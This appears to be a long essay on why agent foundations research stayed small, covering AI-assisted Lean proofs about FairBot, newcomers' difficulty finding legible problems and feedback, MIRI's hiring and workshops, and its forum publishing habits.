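By 2026 AI systems could prove research-level theorems, and researchers were already using them on this kind of work. Duclaux and colleagues describe the arguments about FairBot-like programs as "laborious and error-prone by hand". They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The code runs to about 159,000 lines and was produced over about two months, mostly by AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers designed the definitions, statements and overall structure themselves, and they report that they did not use AI to propose hypotheses or set the direction of the research.

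AI has also found a mistake that experts had missed. A real program cannot search for proofs forever, so in 2019 Andrew Critch published a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. He used it to show that two FairBots with such a limit still cooperate if the limit is large enough. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's proof while checking a list of open problems for Levine, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected one of the theorem's assumptions that July. How large the limit has to be is still an open problem.

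Levine writes that a Claude model produced about 200 pages of open problems for the list in one night, and that he had GPT-5.6 Sol check whether they were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to AI safety. So AI systems are starting to help choose questions as well as answer them, although Levine supplied the survey's overall structure and invites corrections to the list.

These examples mostly involve people who could already do the work. The mathematician who started the September 2026 thread reported that academics were alarmed by amateurs getting major theorems out of GPT with a simple request. One commenter disagreed, writing that the big breakthroughs had come from strong professionals and that "right now the situation rewards high competence."

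*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a forum post about games that a person plays against their own future selves, is the clearest case of a newcomer using AI for the mathematics. A research fellow whom Ngo mentored wrote it and developed the mathematics with substantial AI assistance. One post is weak evidence that AI lowers the technical barrier, and these tools came too late to affect the years in which the program stayed small. But if technical skill was the main barrier, agent foundations should attract many more people over the next few years.

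## How can a newcomer find a problem and tell whether an answer is good?

A newcomer who knows the mathematics still needs a legible problem, one that an outsider can understand, start on and recognize as solved. They also need a feedback loop, a way to learn whether the work is going well before it is finished. A researcher can have either without the other.

The question about FairBot and its mirror image, with a limit on the length of proofs, was clear enough that anyone who understood the two programs could see what would count as an answer. But it stayed open for four years, and someone could have worked on it for most of that time without any sign of progress. By contrast, a summer fellow who talks to an experienced researcher every week gets plenty of feedback, even if neither of them could state the problem clearly enough for a stranger to work on it.

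Agent foundations was short of clear problems and of feedback on answers. A field loses people before they start if they can't find a clear problem to work on. Those who do start without feedback give up or spend years going in the wrong direction.

### The first six months

Suppose a programmer who has taken a course in machine learning wants to make a chatbot less sycophantic, which means less inclined to agree with whatever its user already believes. This would be an ordinary project in empirical alignment work, which consists of experiments on trained models. It might go like this:

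1. Find a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Often somebody else has already written one and published the scores of several models.
2. Run an existing model on the benchmark to get a baseline. Say the model abandons a correct answer to agree with the user in 40 cases out of 100.
3. Change one thing, such as the examples used in training, and run the test again.
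4. If the number falls to 25, check that chance does not explain the difference and that the model has not become worse at other tasks. If it stays at 40, try another change.
5. Write up what worked.

Steps 3 and 4 might take a few days, so the programmer could repeat the loop dozens of times in six months. Most of the changes will probably fail, but the programmer will know that they failed.

Now suppose that someone with a mathematics degree wants to work on agent foundations:

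1. Choose a confusion. LessWrong's topic page, which is also called *Agent foundations*, introduces the subject with a list of "fundamental confusions" drawn mostly from MIRI's work on embedded agency.
2. Propose a formalism, a set of mathematical objects that stand for things like "agent", "environment" and "goal".
3. Prove something about these objects.
4. Argue that they capture the thing that was confusing in the first place.
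5. Post the result and see whether anyone is persuaded. If readers object, decide whether to repair the formalism, replace it, or go back and choose a different confusion.

Only the third step has a check that does not depend on somebody's judgment. The 2014 agenda helps with the first step, since a newcomer can understand the question of what should replace Solomonoff's scheme for a reasoner that is part of its world. But the question includes no test that a replacement must pass, and finding the right test is much of the problem.

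Experienced researchers are stuck at the same place as newcomers. *Deconfusion*, an introductory page on the field, describes them as having strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable and should have provable properties, but as still too confused to define them. So they have few well-posed problems to give a beginner. An experimental group can ask a new member to run a benchmark on another model, which is both useful work and good training.

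Empirical work also has trouble defining what it studies. A model's score on 100 questions may be a poor measure of the kind of sycophancy that matters, but the programmer can leave that worry to the people who wrote the benchmark and still produce a result that others can use. In forum discussion around *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, one participant thought that the median safety researcher is probably a newcomer, who should not be much more ambitious, and that narrow projects are valuable because they give tight feedback. But the same person warned that favoring these projects can distort a community's view of what is important.

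### A correct proof about the wrong thing

A proof can show that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that it uses the right definition of a term such as "agent".

Economists often model an agent as something that maximizes a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. So a newcomer might define an agent as any system whose behavior maximizes some utility function. By that definition a rock is an agent, because it perfectly maximizes the function that gives 1 to the outcome in which the rock stays where it is and 0 to every other outcome. A function like this can be written for any system, whatever it does. A computer could check the proof, but the definition is useless because it does not separate agents from anything else. We know it is useless only because we already had a rough idea of an agent that excludes rocks, and that idea is not part of the mathematics.

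A commenter on Altair's *Agent foundations* proposed a better candidate definition of an agent. Under this definition, an agent actively keeps its internal state within the range it needs to survive, despite outside disturbances, and can represent arbitrary goals and adjust its behavior to reach them. The first condition excludes rocks but, as the commenter noted, includes every living thing, so the second condition has to narrow the definition further.

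This definition has the opposite problem of excluding too much. A chess program pursues a win but does not keep itself within any survivable range, and a theory of dangerous AI systems should probably cover a much more capable system of that kind. One could drop the first condition or insist that chess programs are not agents. Which is better depends on what the theory is for, so proving more theorems about the definition would not settle it.

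A similar objection applies to the definition of corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction. One commenter pointed out that if corrigibility means doing whatever one is told, then an empty Python terminal, where a programmer types commands, is already a corrigible AI. The commenter felt that something was missing but found it hard to say what.

In MIRI's 2018 update, Soares could not say what "reasoning about the real world" means. He rejected the idea that it requires correct physics, then suggested that it might mean building internal models that are small representations of all of reality. He then asked why a hunter-gatherer's confused thoughts about a forest full of spirits should count as such a representation when a chessboard does not. He had no answer, and suspected that the questions were confused too.

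Counterexamples like these give real feedback for little effort. Anyone can look for one, and a good one can refute a definition in a minute. But a definition may survive only because its critics missed a counterexample, so the method is much better at showing that a proposal is wrong than that it's right. A newcomer could spend six months having proposals refuted and learn a good deal, but would have little to show a funder.

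Even a deep theorem leaves open whether it applies to the real world. Altair's main critic gave the example of coherence arguments, which show, roughly, that a chooser must act as if it maximizes a utility function to avoid certain inconsistencies, such as accepting a series of trades that is sure to leave it worse off. The critic had seen many bad arguments that used these results to treat real AI systems as utility maximizers. People behave like agents in some ways and not in others, and the critic thought that working out which aspects of thinking fit the model might be the most important question of all. Answering that question takes observation, though Altair, who thinks researchers already have enough observations, would say it takes a better understanding of them.

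### The 2022 exchange about missing pathways

*Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, from January 2022, explained how these difficulties affected newcomers. The post described "MIRI-style" research as much harder to get into than safety research based on machine learning. Its author was undecided about whether agent foundations mattered and was pursuing it mainly because it suited their abilities.

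The reply that shaped the discussion accepted nearly every point in the post but disputed the cause.

The commenter argued that the pathways were missing because the research was preparadigmatic. In the commenter's view, nobody yet knew how to frame the problems, which skills to teach, or what standards to judge work by, and people who simply picked some would probably pick wrongly. The table pairs the gaps with the commenter's explanations.

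| What newcomers lacked | The commenter's explanation |
|---|---|
| Internships and workshops at MIRI | MIRI had tried both, and they had produced few new theorists |
| Good study materials | Nobody knows which knowledge or skills the work requires |
| An ordinary job in which to build relevant skills | There is no standard set of skills that an employer could recognize as useful |
| A route through a master's degree and a PhD | Nobody knows what a PhD in alignment would contain |
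| Something equivalent to submitting a paper | Without shared standards, the credibility it gave would probably be fake |
| Peers and mentors with similar interests | Researchers have no shared way of framing the problems, and a mix is better than settling on a wrong one |

The commenter added that most people doing this research think that most of the others are going about it all wrong.

Several of the post's complaints got no direct answer. MIRI was publishing less, and although the author supported this on safety grounds, it made contributing harder. General programs for people entering AI safety concentrated on machine learning and may not have been equipped to evaluate other work. Newcomers also had to spend time learning about machine learning research to join the community's conversations. With fewer courses and programs to try, people had fewer ways to find out whether the work suited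 them, and if it didn't, what they had learned would be of little use elsewhere.

The post also estimated that a newcomer would most likely have to save enough to live on for 3 to 12 months and, in that time, produce something good enough to win support. Three months might be enough for someone who had already read most of the material and made substantial progress in their free time, but getting a grant would take another month or two. The author suspected that the need for savings kept some people from trying and delayed many of the rest. They found this odd when AI safety had plenty of money and MIRI had not even bothered with a fundraiser that year.

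The commenter's most controversial claim was that the obstacles were useful. The commenter argued that finding new paths, learning unfamiliar skills and explaining one's own standards are central to the research, so a pipeline that didn't force people to do these things would not select those suited to it. The commenter thought a better pipeline was possible in principle, but it would have to train people to build their own paradigms, and the commenter knew of nobody who had done that at scale.

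The post's defender replied that some of the obstacles selected for people who had savings or happened to live in the San Francisco Bay Area, rather than for this ability. Philosophy has no agreed framework either, so philosophers teach a wide range of perspectives in the hope that some will inspire the student, even if none is correct. The commenter answered that the problem was worth working on, but that copying the education and career paths of established fields would not solve it.

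### Do the obstacles select the right people?

The commenter was probably right about several of the gaps. If researchers disagree about which skills matter, no one can write a standard textbook. MIRI's poor results from internships and workshops suggest that a shortage of places in such programs was not the only problem.

But a field can support beginners before it has a paradigm. Philosophers disagree about methods and often about whether a question makes sense, yet philosophy has degrees, supervisors and paid posts. Kuhn's account also supports this, since he held that a paradigm wins its status by solving a few problems that practitioners already regard as pressing. They can therefore agree on some of the problems before they agree on how to solve them. A short list of problems that several rival camps wanted solved would have helped newcomers without committing anyone to a framework.

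The claim about selection is weaker still. An obstacle selects well if most of the people it stops would have failed anyway. Having to find one's own research direction may select well, because researchers have to do that anyway, but having to find several months' rent does not. Newcomers faced both obstacles at once, and nobody kept track of those who gave up, so the quality of those who got through doesn't show that the obstacles selected well.

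Money was less of a problem for established researchers. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a guide by a researcher on the theory side, reports an income of about $90,000 a year. Each grant application took about a day of work, and decisions usually came in about a month. The hard part was getting far enough to make a convincing first application. A small stipend could have paid for the time this took, but it wouldn't have made the research any easier.

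An incubator called Refine tested part of the argument later in 2022. Conjecture, a London AI company, ran it for people who would develop their own, radically different approaches to alignment. It covered conceptual alignment research in general, not just agent foundations. Adam Shimi, who ran the program, scored the results as zero out of five in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Of the five participants, two were pursuing ideas of their own that were not radically different from established ones, and one was still developing an idea. Another had found an opportunity in building up the field, and the last needed to learn more before working on alignment directly.

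The participants had the mentors, peers and feedback that the 2022 post had asked for. They wrote about 25 forum posts, and several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had gained a deep understanding of the problem. So the program taught people about alignment, but they had not founded new approaches when Shimi wrote, a few weeks after it ended. This supports the commenter's point that a smoother path is not enough.

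It does not show that a rough path is better, and five people are too few to settle much. Shimi blamed his own overly narrow advertising and loose selection rather than the participants' comfort. He also wished he had begun with a survey of existing work, explicit exercises, and an early effort to find holes in everyone's picture of alignment. A program can teach these things without a paradigm. His list of the traits that such researchers need separates the ability to generate ideas from the ability to tolerate "the emotional and material difficulties of independent research", which is close to the distinction in the rejoinder.

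One commenter on the 2022 post knew several people who were interested in agent foundations but felt adrift and found it hard to contribute. This is consistent with unclear problems keeping people out, though it's only one person's impression.

### Judging progress without experiments

In 2018 Soares conceded that outsiders would find MIRI's progress hard to see. How much a result reduced confusion had to be judged mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible. MIRI's researchers were confident anyway because they had "long-term models of what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress." For example, a way around Löb's theorem is an important step to someone who believes that an AI system must be able to trust its successors, but only a neat result in logic to someone who doesn't. Newcomers have to absorb such a model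 before they can use it to tell whether they are making progress.

Soares also compared agent foundations with the engineering-heavy research that MIRI had recently begun, which seemed to "give out its own guideposts" more than the old agenda did. MIRI had previously needed new staff whose research taste, their sense of which questions and answers are worth pursuing, was extremely close to its own, and it could now relax this requirement somewhat. In other words, agent foundations researchers had relied on taste where the work itself gave them too little guidance.

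The outcome of the newer work is one of the few available tests of MIRI's judgment. In 2018 Soares wrote that none of the people involved expected it to die soon, and some hoped it might eventually open a way to attack the whole list of basic alignment problems. By the end of 2020 he reported that it had largely failed. MIRI deserves credit for noticing within about two years and saying so. But its researchers had misjudged the promise of a project that was supposed to be easier to judge than agent foundations, which is a reason to doubt their sense of what was promising in agent foundations.

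Soares's historical examples are of limited help to a newcomer. He wrote that Michael Faraday understood electromagnetism through intuitions he could convey only in hundreds of pages of notes, until James Clerk Maxwell expressed them in a few equations that others could learn. The example shows the value of making an intuition precise, but Faraday's notes recorded laboratory work, so he had feedback from the start.

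The dispute came up again in 2025, in the comments on Altair's post. One commenter listed foundational ideas that came from philosophical or mathematical thinking, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, many of Galileo's concepts, information theory and Turing machines. The commenter argued that most experiments lead nowhere too, so the many forgotten theories do not show that theorizing is a bad approach, and that its successes have been very valuable.

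Altair's critic replied that theories in physics succeeded because scientists went on to test them, repair them and discard the mistaken ones. The critic saw a failed experiment as a sign that this process was working, and argued that theorists who cannot imagine a relevant experiment have no way to discover that their theory is unsuitable. The critic was happy with philosophical reflection but thought mathematics could make people feel more certain than they should that their model fits the world.

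The critic's argument is convincing for physics, but not for Turing machines. In the 1930s, mathematicians defined computation in several quite different ways, and all the definitions turned out to cover the same functions. This convinced people, without any experiment, that they had found the right concept. Agent foundations could in principle get the same kind of evidence if researchers who started from different ideas of an agent kept arriving at equivalent definitions. This had not happened by 2022, if most of them thought that most of the others were going about it all wrong.

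Altair checks his own ideas more modestly, by looking for papers that have already developed them and testing them on other researchers. Both checks depend on knowing the literature and the right people, so they work much better for him than for a beginner.

Some theory does make predictions about existing models that newcomers can test. The commenter who had correctly predicted that language models could approximate Solomonoff's scheme also cited Peter Bloem, who reportedly found that training a model first on a Solomonoff-like task made it better at predicting text. A student could repeat or extend either experiment, though both test a theory of learning more directly than a theory of agents.

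In a forum dialogue, Alex Altair and Elizabeth also discussed studying how chaos theory acquired a paradigm, to work out what one would look like in a field closer to mathematics than to science. One possible definition was a set of methods that people generally agree are successful at solving problems, which areas of mathematics could have. A paradigm in this sense would leave open which problems to work on, and beginners in agent foundations get stuck on that choice.

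The question was still open in 2026. That year, Fernand0 titled one post in the series *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations* "'AF needs empirical grounding' is a meaningless valley of compromise." Some advice for beginners also discourages them. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* offers "better-than-nothing" guidance to people who want to work on the hardest technical questions, but first says that its author doesn't especially think they should try.

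## Was there a shortage of suitable people, or did MIRI set its hiring bar too high?

A newcomer who had found a good problem and made some progress on it still needed a place to work, and until 2024 that usually meant MIRI. So MIRI's hiring bar for ability and fit affected the size of the whole program. People at MIRI often said suitable researchers were very scarce. Some applicants and outsiders thought MIRI was overlooking suitable people, or not trying hard to find them.

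### What MIRI asked for

In the mid-2010s MIRI wanted "top research talent" and could take only a few people. Malo Bourgon, a MIRI program manager who later became its chief executive, told an interviewer that candidates needed an interest in MIRI's problems and strong talent in mathematics or another quantitative subject, and that more academic training would help but wasn't necessary. He encouraged more people to try the problems but advised them to have a backup plan. MIRI's research team had just doubled, so MIRI did not plan to look for new researchers for the next six months.

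MIRI recruited researchers in stages rather than through an ordinary application process. A candidate might begin by attending a MIRIx workshop, a local study group whose expenses MIRI paid, or by posting ideas on MIRI's research forum. The candidate would then attend a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area, which Bourgon considered essential, and might do part-time contract work before receiving a full-time offer. MIRI paid for travel to its own workshops, including international flights. The process let MIRI's researchers get to know each candidate over a long period, but it couldn't handle many people at once, and it suited those with time to spare.

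In MIRI's 2018 update, Soares wrote that until then MIRI had known how to speed up its research only with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician" who also shared its research taste. Requiring both would leave few candidates even if strong mathematicians were plentiful, because few of them would share one small group's taste in unsolved problems.

MIRI hoped to find more people for the engineering-heavy research it had begun in 2017. Soares wanted programmers about as good as Google's better ones, but he told readers that they did not need a PhD, a background in machine learning or any research experience. He was trying to encourage people, and wrote that nobody needed "a 1-in-a-million test score or a halo of destiny." Recruits would still have to be fairly close to MIRI in taste and willing to move to Berkeley.

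Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI computer scientist who did most of the technical interviews, said in November 2018 that MIRI would hire dozens of engineers if it could, and would probably hire about ten in the next year. It hired about five. He explained that he had come to think MIRI should be pickier, because small differences in competence made large differences to output. MIRI's engineers wrote very abstract code, mostly in Haskell, and had few managers, so they had to decide for themselves what to work on. He had also become more selective about fit with MIRI's culture and preferred to try people out as interns before making offers.

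Shlegeris thought it plausible that with more management MIRI could have hired engineers who were great in many ways but lacked the specific strengths it then required. If so, MIRI was partly short of managers, and some of the people it turned down would have been suitable if it had been organized differently.

However, MIRI nearly met its overall hiring target. At the end of 2017 it planned to hire around ten research staff in two years, and MIRI (2019) reported in its December fundraiser that it had hired eight, with a ninth due to start in February. That would bring the research team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial. This is twice the 10 researchers that the 2025 analysis of the field's growth counts at MIRI in every year, but MIRI didn't report how many of the 20 worked on agent foundations. The four newest included a software engineer from Google and OpenAI, and Evan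 Hubinger, who planned to work on the alignment of machine-learning systems.

MIRI intended to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021, but it soon cut back. In the forum thread *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work* (2021), MIRI board member Anna Salamon said that the pandemic had slowed hiring for jobs that usually began with an in-person internship, and that some of the research programs were regrouping before they considered expanding again. MIRI had made three hires in the previous few months, all for niche positions. The low hiring numbers after 2020 are therefore poor evidence of a shortage of suitable people, because MIRI had stopped looking for most of the people it had wanted a year earlier.

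### What the workshops produced

MIRI found most of its hires and trial workers at the AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops, which it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality. Participants spent four and a half days, with all expenses paid, on AI risk and methods of reasoning. In 2018 Shlegeris admitted only people he thought were probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar. MIRI ran eight workshops in 2019 and planned ten for 2020. By 2023 it was no longer planning any, according to the program's web page, *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*.

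In its 2019 fundraiser, MIRI credited its workshops with a good number of hires, at MIRI and at other AI safety organizations, but gave no total. If 15 people attended each workshop, which is only a guess, the 2019 series alone brought in 120 people, while MIRI hired nine researchers by all routes combined in a little over two years. So most of the people Shlegeris thought technically good enough for MIRI did not go to work there. Many of them probably never wanted to, and the organizers also hoped to send people into other AI safety careers. But strong programmers willing to spend several days on AI risk do not seem to have been scarce.

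The MIRI Summer Fellows Program was the better route for mathematicians who wanted to work on agent foundations. MIRI (2019) advertised the fifth annual program as an extended retreat from 9 to 24 August. Fellows would learn reasoning techniques and MIRI's perspective on AI safety, then spend several days working on open questions with MIRI's staff. In the summer of 2018 MIRI took 30 fellows and 6 interns, more people than its research team had in early 2020.

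MIRI did not publish how many fellows kept working on agent foundations, but it can't have been a large share. If all five programs were as big as the one in 2018, there were 150 fellows. If one in five had stayed in agent foundations, the field would have gained 30 researchers, but its organizations had only about 18 at their peak in 2023. Either far fewer than one in five stayed, or many who stayed worked independently and are missing from the counts.

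A commenter on *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* remarked that MIRI's internships and workshops had produced few new theorists. These results are the best evidence that suitable people were scarce, because MIRI could choose its participants and they worked directly with its researchers.

But two weeks is a short time to learn a subject that has no textbook and few clear problems. A student in an established field usually gets several years with a supervisor, so the weak results of a short retreat don't show how many people could have learned the work with more help. MIRI might have tested this with a longer program. Another commenter on the 2022 post had spoken with people at MIRI about something like a PhD apprenticeship and found "not much interest." The commenter guessed at several reasons, including an unacademic culture, a belief that MIRI already had the smartest people,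 the time that teaching would take, and a lack of organizational energy. Nobody from MIRI confirmed any of them in the discussion.

MIRI's priorities may explain its lack of interest in training. In 2018 Soares wrote that MIRI was aiming only at research progress, not at building the field, and that outreach was not one of its strengths. He believed that the kind of advances MIRI wanted regularly came from relatively small communities and spread quickly once the ideas had become coherent. That belief would have given him less reason to worry about a small team or to spend his best researchers' time on students.

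Some of the people MIRI wanted also turned it down, and changing its hiring bar would not have brought them in. In 2019 Shlegeris said that when someone he would have been excited to work with decided against alignment, the most common reason was that they had chosen other work they thought important, such as another cause within effective altruism. He also knew of people more technically competent than himself who had chosen other jobs. One had a comfortable, highly paid job and didn't want the inconvenience of moving, and another thought that human-level AI was probably a long way off.

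### Yudkowsky's claim that few people can do the work

By 2022 Yudkowsky had little hope that any kind of recruitment would help. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is his numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He wrote that he had noticed these difficulties without anyone persuading him, and that he did not know how to train that ability into others. He argued that reading the list and agreeing with it would not make someone a core researcher, because a core researcher would need to be able to write it unprompted. He had "tried really really hard" to replace himself before his health got worse, but he was still writing the list himself.

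He doubted that paying $5 million each to acknowledged geniuses from other fields would produce great alignment work. He thought people who excel where feedback is quick might do less well without it, and probably would not know where the real difficulties were. He also thought funders could not judge their work unless he evaluated it for them, which he did not have the stamina to do. He conceded that very talented people who were interested and had done the reading had better chances than someone chosen at random, especially if they were still in their twenties. He was slightly more hopeful about separating large rewards promised to anyone who produced good work from advance payments to people who might produce it later.

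Yudkowsky's years of trying to find a successor are evidence of a shortage, since few people had tried as hard to recruit for this work. His test of whether anyone else had written the same list is much weaker evidence. Hubinger called it unfair, because everyone who writes an overview includes different things. He said that he, Garrabrant, Richard Ngo or Paul Christiano had already written about every core technical idea in the list, and gave references for each. Others thought that Yudkowsky's list was clearer and franker about the danger than those earlier writings, and that some of Hubinger's references did not match the ideas he cited them for. But a researcher could have understood most of these problems without wanting to put them into one list.

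Christiano, a co-author of the FairBot results who became a leading alignment researcher, responded with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that relatively few researchers were working effectively on the technical problems most important for existential risk. But he attributed this partly to people choosing the most tractable research and caring too little about the long-term future, not to the rarity of some mental ability. He also thought Yudkowsky had no special expertise in how research makes progress. In his view, society had spent very little effort on alignment, and MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve, so its failures were weak evidence of how hard alignment is.

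Christiano was writing about the difficulty of alignment, but the same doubt applies to MIRI's hiring. An institute that has made limited progress may not know what sort of person would make more. Yudkowsky's own account supports this doubt, because he described the crucial ability as opaque to him, and an interviewer can't reliably test for an ability that nobody can describe.

### Would money have found more people?

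Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, defended MIRI in *Have You Tried Hiring People?*, a forum thread from 2022. MIRI had plenty of money by then and, according to him, was desperate for more useful research. Critics asked why it did not offer higher salaries. Kokotajlo answered that higher salaries work when an employer can easily measure results, but that when someone has to read each report, check its facts and listen to the argument for why it matters, every extra researcher takes up the good researchers' limited time. He also thought the best researchers might be many times as productive as people who were merely very good.

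His other argument was that money had already failed to attract people. If a six-figure salary could motivate many smart people to work on alignment, he asked, why had nobody sent MIRI a useful extension of logical induction and asked for a job? One reader replied that they had never heard of anyone offering six figures, and might have signed up if they had. If outsiders did not know about the pay, MIRI cannot have tested whether it would attract them.

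The critics had looked at MIRI's careers page, where MIRI wrote that it was hiring less than in recent years. Candidates for a research fellowship had to have attended at least one research workshop. MIRI also recommended that they attend several meetings of the nearest MIRIx group and post novel ideas on its forum. One critic searched for about ten minutes and found no workshop listed after 2018. The critic also worked out that the MIRIx group closest to Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, was six hours away by car. The critic estimated that MIRI could have tried a specialist recruiter for $50,000 to $100,000 per hire.

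Kokotajlo had heard that Open Philanthropy tried something like ordinary recruitment a few years earlier and that it failed. He recalled that MIRI had once paid strong academics in relevant fields to engage with its work. He wasn't sure of the details of either, and he said the whole situation was a mystery to him. He was probably right that judging research takes a lot of expert time. But MIRI's careers page fits poorly with a desperate search for researchers, whatever its leaders wanted in private.

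### Why few hires can't show that talent is scarce

The number of hires reveals little, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 20 are suitable. The employer can't tell which ones, so it uses a test.

A loose test passes half of the suitable people and 2% of the others, so about 30 people pass and 10 of them are suitable. A strict test passes a fifth of the suitable people and 0.1% of the others, so about 5 people pass and 4 of them are suitable, but the employer misses the other 16.

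An employer might have 1,000 applicants, only 5 of them suitable, and a very good test that passes 4 of the 5 and 0.1% of the others.

| Case | Suitable applicants | Suitable people who pass | Unsuitable people who pass | Suitable people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose test | 20 | 10 | about 20 | 10 |
| Strict test | 20 | 4 | about 1 | 16 |
| Very good test, few suitable applicants | 5 | 4 | about 1 | 1 |

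In the last two cases the employer hires 5 people and 4 of them do well. The employer can't tell these cases apart from the inside, and in both it would naturally conclude that good people are very rare. But in one of them it rejected 16 people who could have done the job. It could only find this out by following the people it rejected, or by hiring some of them anyway.

The strict test may still be the right choice. If each suitable hire adds 1 unit of useful work, and each unsuitable one takes up time in which others could have done c units, the loose test produces 10 − 20c units and the strict one 4 − c. The loose test is better only if c is below about 0.3. When a small team of researchers has to supervise everyone, as at MIRI, c could easily be higher than that. Kokotajlo's point about expert time amounts to a claim that c is large.

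MIRI could have been right to set a strict hiring bar and still have overlooked many suitable people. In a growing field, a second employer with a different test might hire some of the people the first one missed, but for most of its history agent foundations had no second employer of any size.

### People MIRI turned down

Two public accounts describe what happened to rejected applicants. Both applicants were programmers, so the accounts are only indirect evidence about mathematicians who wanted to work on agent foundations.

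In *AIRCS Workshop*, Arthur described being invited to California before MIRI had the result of his test, a paid two-day project on which he did well. About half a week after the workshop, MIRI decided not to go further with him for the time being. Shlegeris replied that he thought Arthur was really smart and a good programmer, but that the workshop had confirmed his suspicion that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit immediately. Arthur wrote that he had thought MIRI might be content to hire programmers who needed some time to teach themselves the subject.

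Shlegeris's decision was reasonable for an employer that needed someone right away. But Arthur failed on something he could have learned, which shows that the number of suitable people depends on how long the employer is willing to train them.

The second applicant wrote *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next*. She applied to be a software engineer in February 2020 and hoped eventually to become a researcher. The testing company told her she had done particularly well, but Shlegeris rejected her and sent a list of tasks she could do to impress him. She picked one, eight chapters of exercises in the proof language Lean, and he told her it had worked. Two months later he wrote that the pandemic had disrupted hiring and that he would put her on a list of people to contact when it resumed. Nobody had contacted her by June 2022, but by then she had been accepted into a training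 program for alignment research.

She suspected that MIRI had not needed more programmers after February 2020 and was looking for people with new research ideas. A former employee who had handled some applications gave a more mundane explanation in the comments. MIRI tracked applicants, but the commenter did not think anyone had checked whether people were getting lost or measured how quickly they got a reply. Applicants the staff did not quite know how to evaluate had often waited a long time, and some never heard back.

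This matters beyond one applicant's bad experience. In a field without agreed standards, the most unusual candidates are the hardest to evaluate, and at MIRI they were the most likely to be left waiting. An applicant rejected by a strict test can reapply or try elsewhere, but she pointed out that someone told to wait may not reapply at all.

The 2022 discussion that described interested people as adrift also called their situation a waste of talent. Nobody tracked these people either, so there is no way to know how many would have done good work. They and the rejected programmers show that MIRI had a pool of willing people whose ability it never properly tested, but they don't prove that its bar was too high.

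### The same problem across AI safety

Other AI safety organizations hired this way too. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman, who did the interviews, concluded that organizations across the field had become extremely selective because they had too few senior people to supervise new ones. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls, even when there is money for more. So employers mostly wanted people who could work independently from the start.

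Employers thought the best signal of this was having worked directly with the candidate, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. They valued these above interviews, credentials and even publications, for much the same reason that MIRI put candidates through workshops and trial work. They also considered research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. These are Teichman's impressions from interviews, not a count, but they suggest that MIRI's requirements were an early and extreme version of those common in the field.

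Some interviewees thought the usual three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. This is another reason not to read much into what MIRI's summer fellows did after two weeks. Others preferred four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many candidates. This would combine a looser first test with a second one before a permanent offer.

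Strict selection continued as the field grew. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a summary of published evidence on hiring, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that many leave places unfilled. It argues that the programs are probably losing promising people, partly because reviewers with thousands of applications can spend little time on each and even the best selection methods predict performance only moderately well. Still, it projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete these fellowships in 2026, several times the size of the technical AI safety workforce in 2025.

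A high hiring bar doesn't by itself keep a field small. The rest of AI safety also had strict employers and a shortage of mentors, but it had many employers and fellowships, so someone rejected by one could apply to another. Agent foundations had MIRI, a few small groups and some independent researchers. If MIRI's bar had been the main obstacle, the people it rejected should have built up the other groups, but those groups stayed very small.

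MIRI's bar may have held back those groups indirectly, because MIRI employed many of the people who could have trained their staff. A researcher with a hiring target of ten had little reason to spend years teaching people who would work somewhere else. The new team at Resolution will face the same choice. It plans to recruit experienced researchers before juniors, as Teichman's interviewees would probably do, but very few experienced agent foundations researchers are left to hire.

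## What did publishing on forums, and then not publishing, do to recruitment?

People had to come across MIRI's research before they could apply to work there or start on its problems independently. Until 2018 MIRI usually shared its findings, but it published many of them where few academics would look. From 2018 it kept most new results private.

### Where the work appeared

MIRI first released many of its early papers itself, as technical reports without outside review. Some later appeared at a workshop or conference or in a journal, often after a long wait. The examples below come from MIRI's publication list, its record of revisions, and *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalog of safety research that Riedel and Deibel released in December 2020.

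| Paper | First public version | Later venue |
|---|---|---|
| *The Value Learning Problem* | Technical report, January 2015 | Workshop on ethics for AI, 2016; reprinted in a 2018 collection |
| *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* | 2016 | Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2016 |
| *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* | Preprint, 2016 | *Journal of Applied Logics*, 2020 |
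| *Cheating Death in Damascus* | Available by 2017 | Formal publication, 2020 |

MIRI released logical induction in 2016 as a preprint and an abridged technical report. MIRI could be slow to advertise finished papers. Its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) called the announcement of Critch's 2019 paper on proofs of limited length "belated".

Most of the discussion took place online, and from about 2015 MIRI ran a research forum at agentfoundations.org. Malo Bourgon told an interviewer that anyone could submit a link to something they had written elsewhere, and that it would appear on the site if it got two upvotes. The Alignment Forum replaced this site in 2018, opening as a test version in July and launching officially on 29 October. According to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page, its founders wanted a place where the top researchers could discuss new ideas and new researchers could find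 their way in. But membership depended heavily on trust, and one researcher who asked about the criteria warned that it could look like an "old boys' club".

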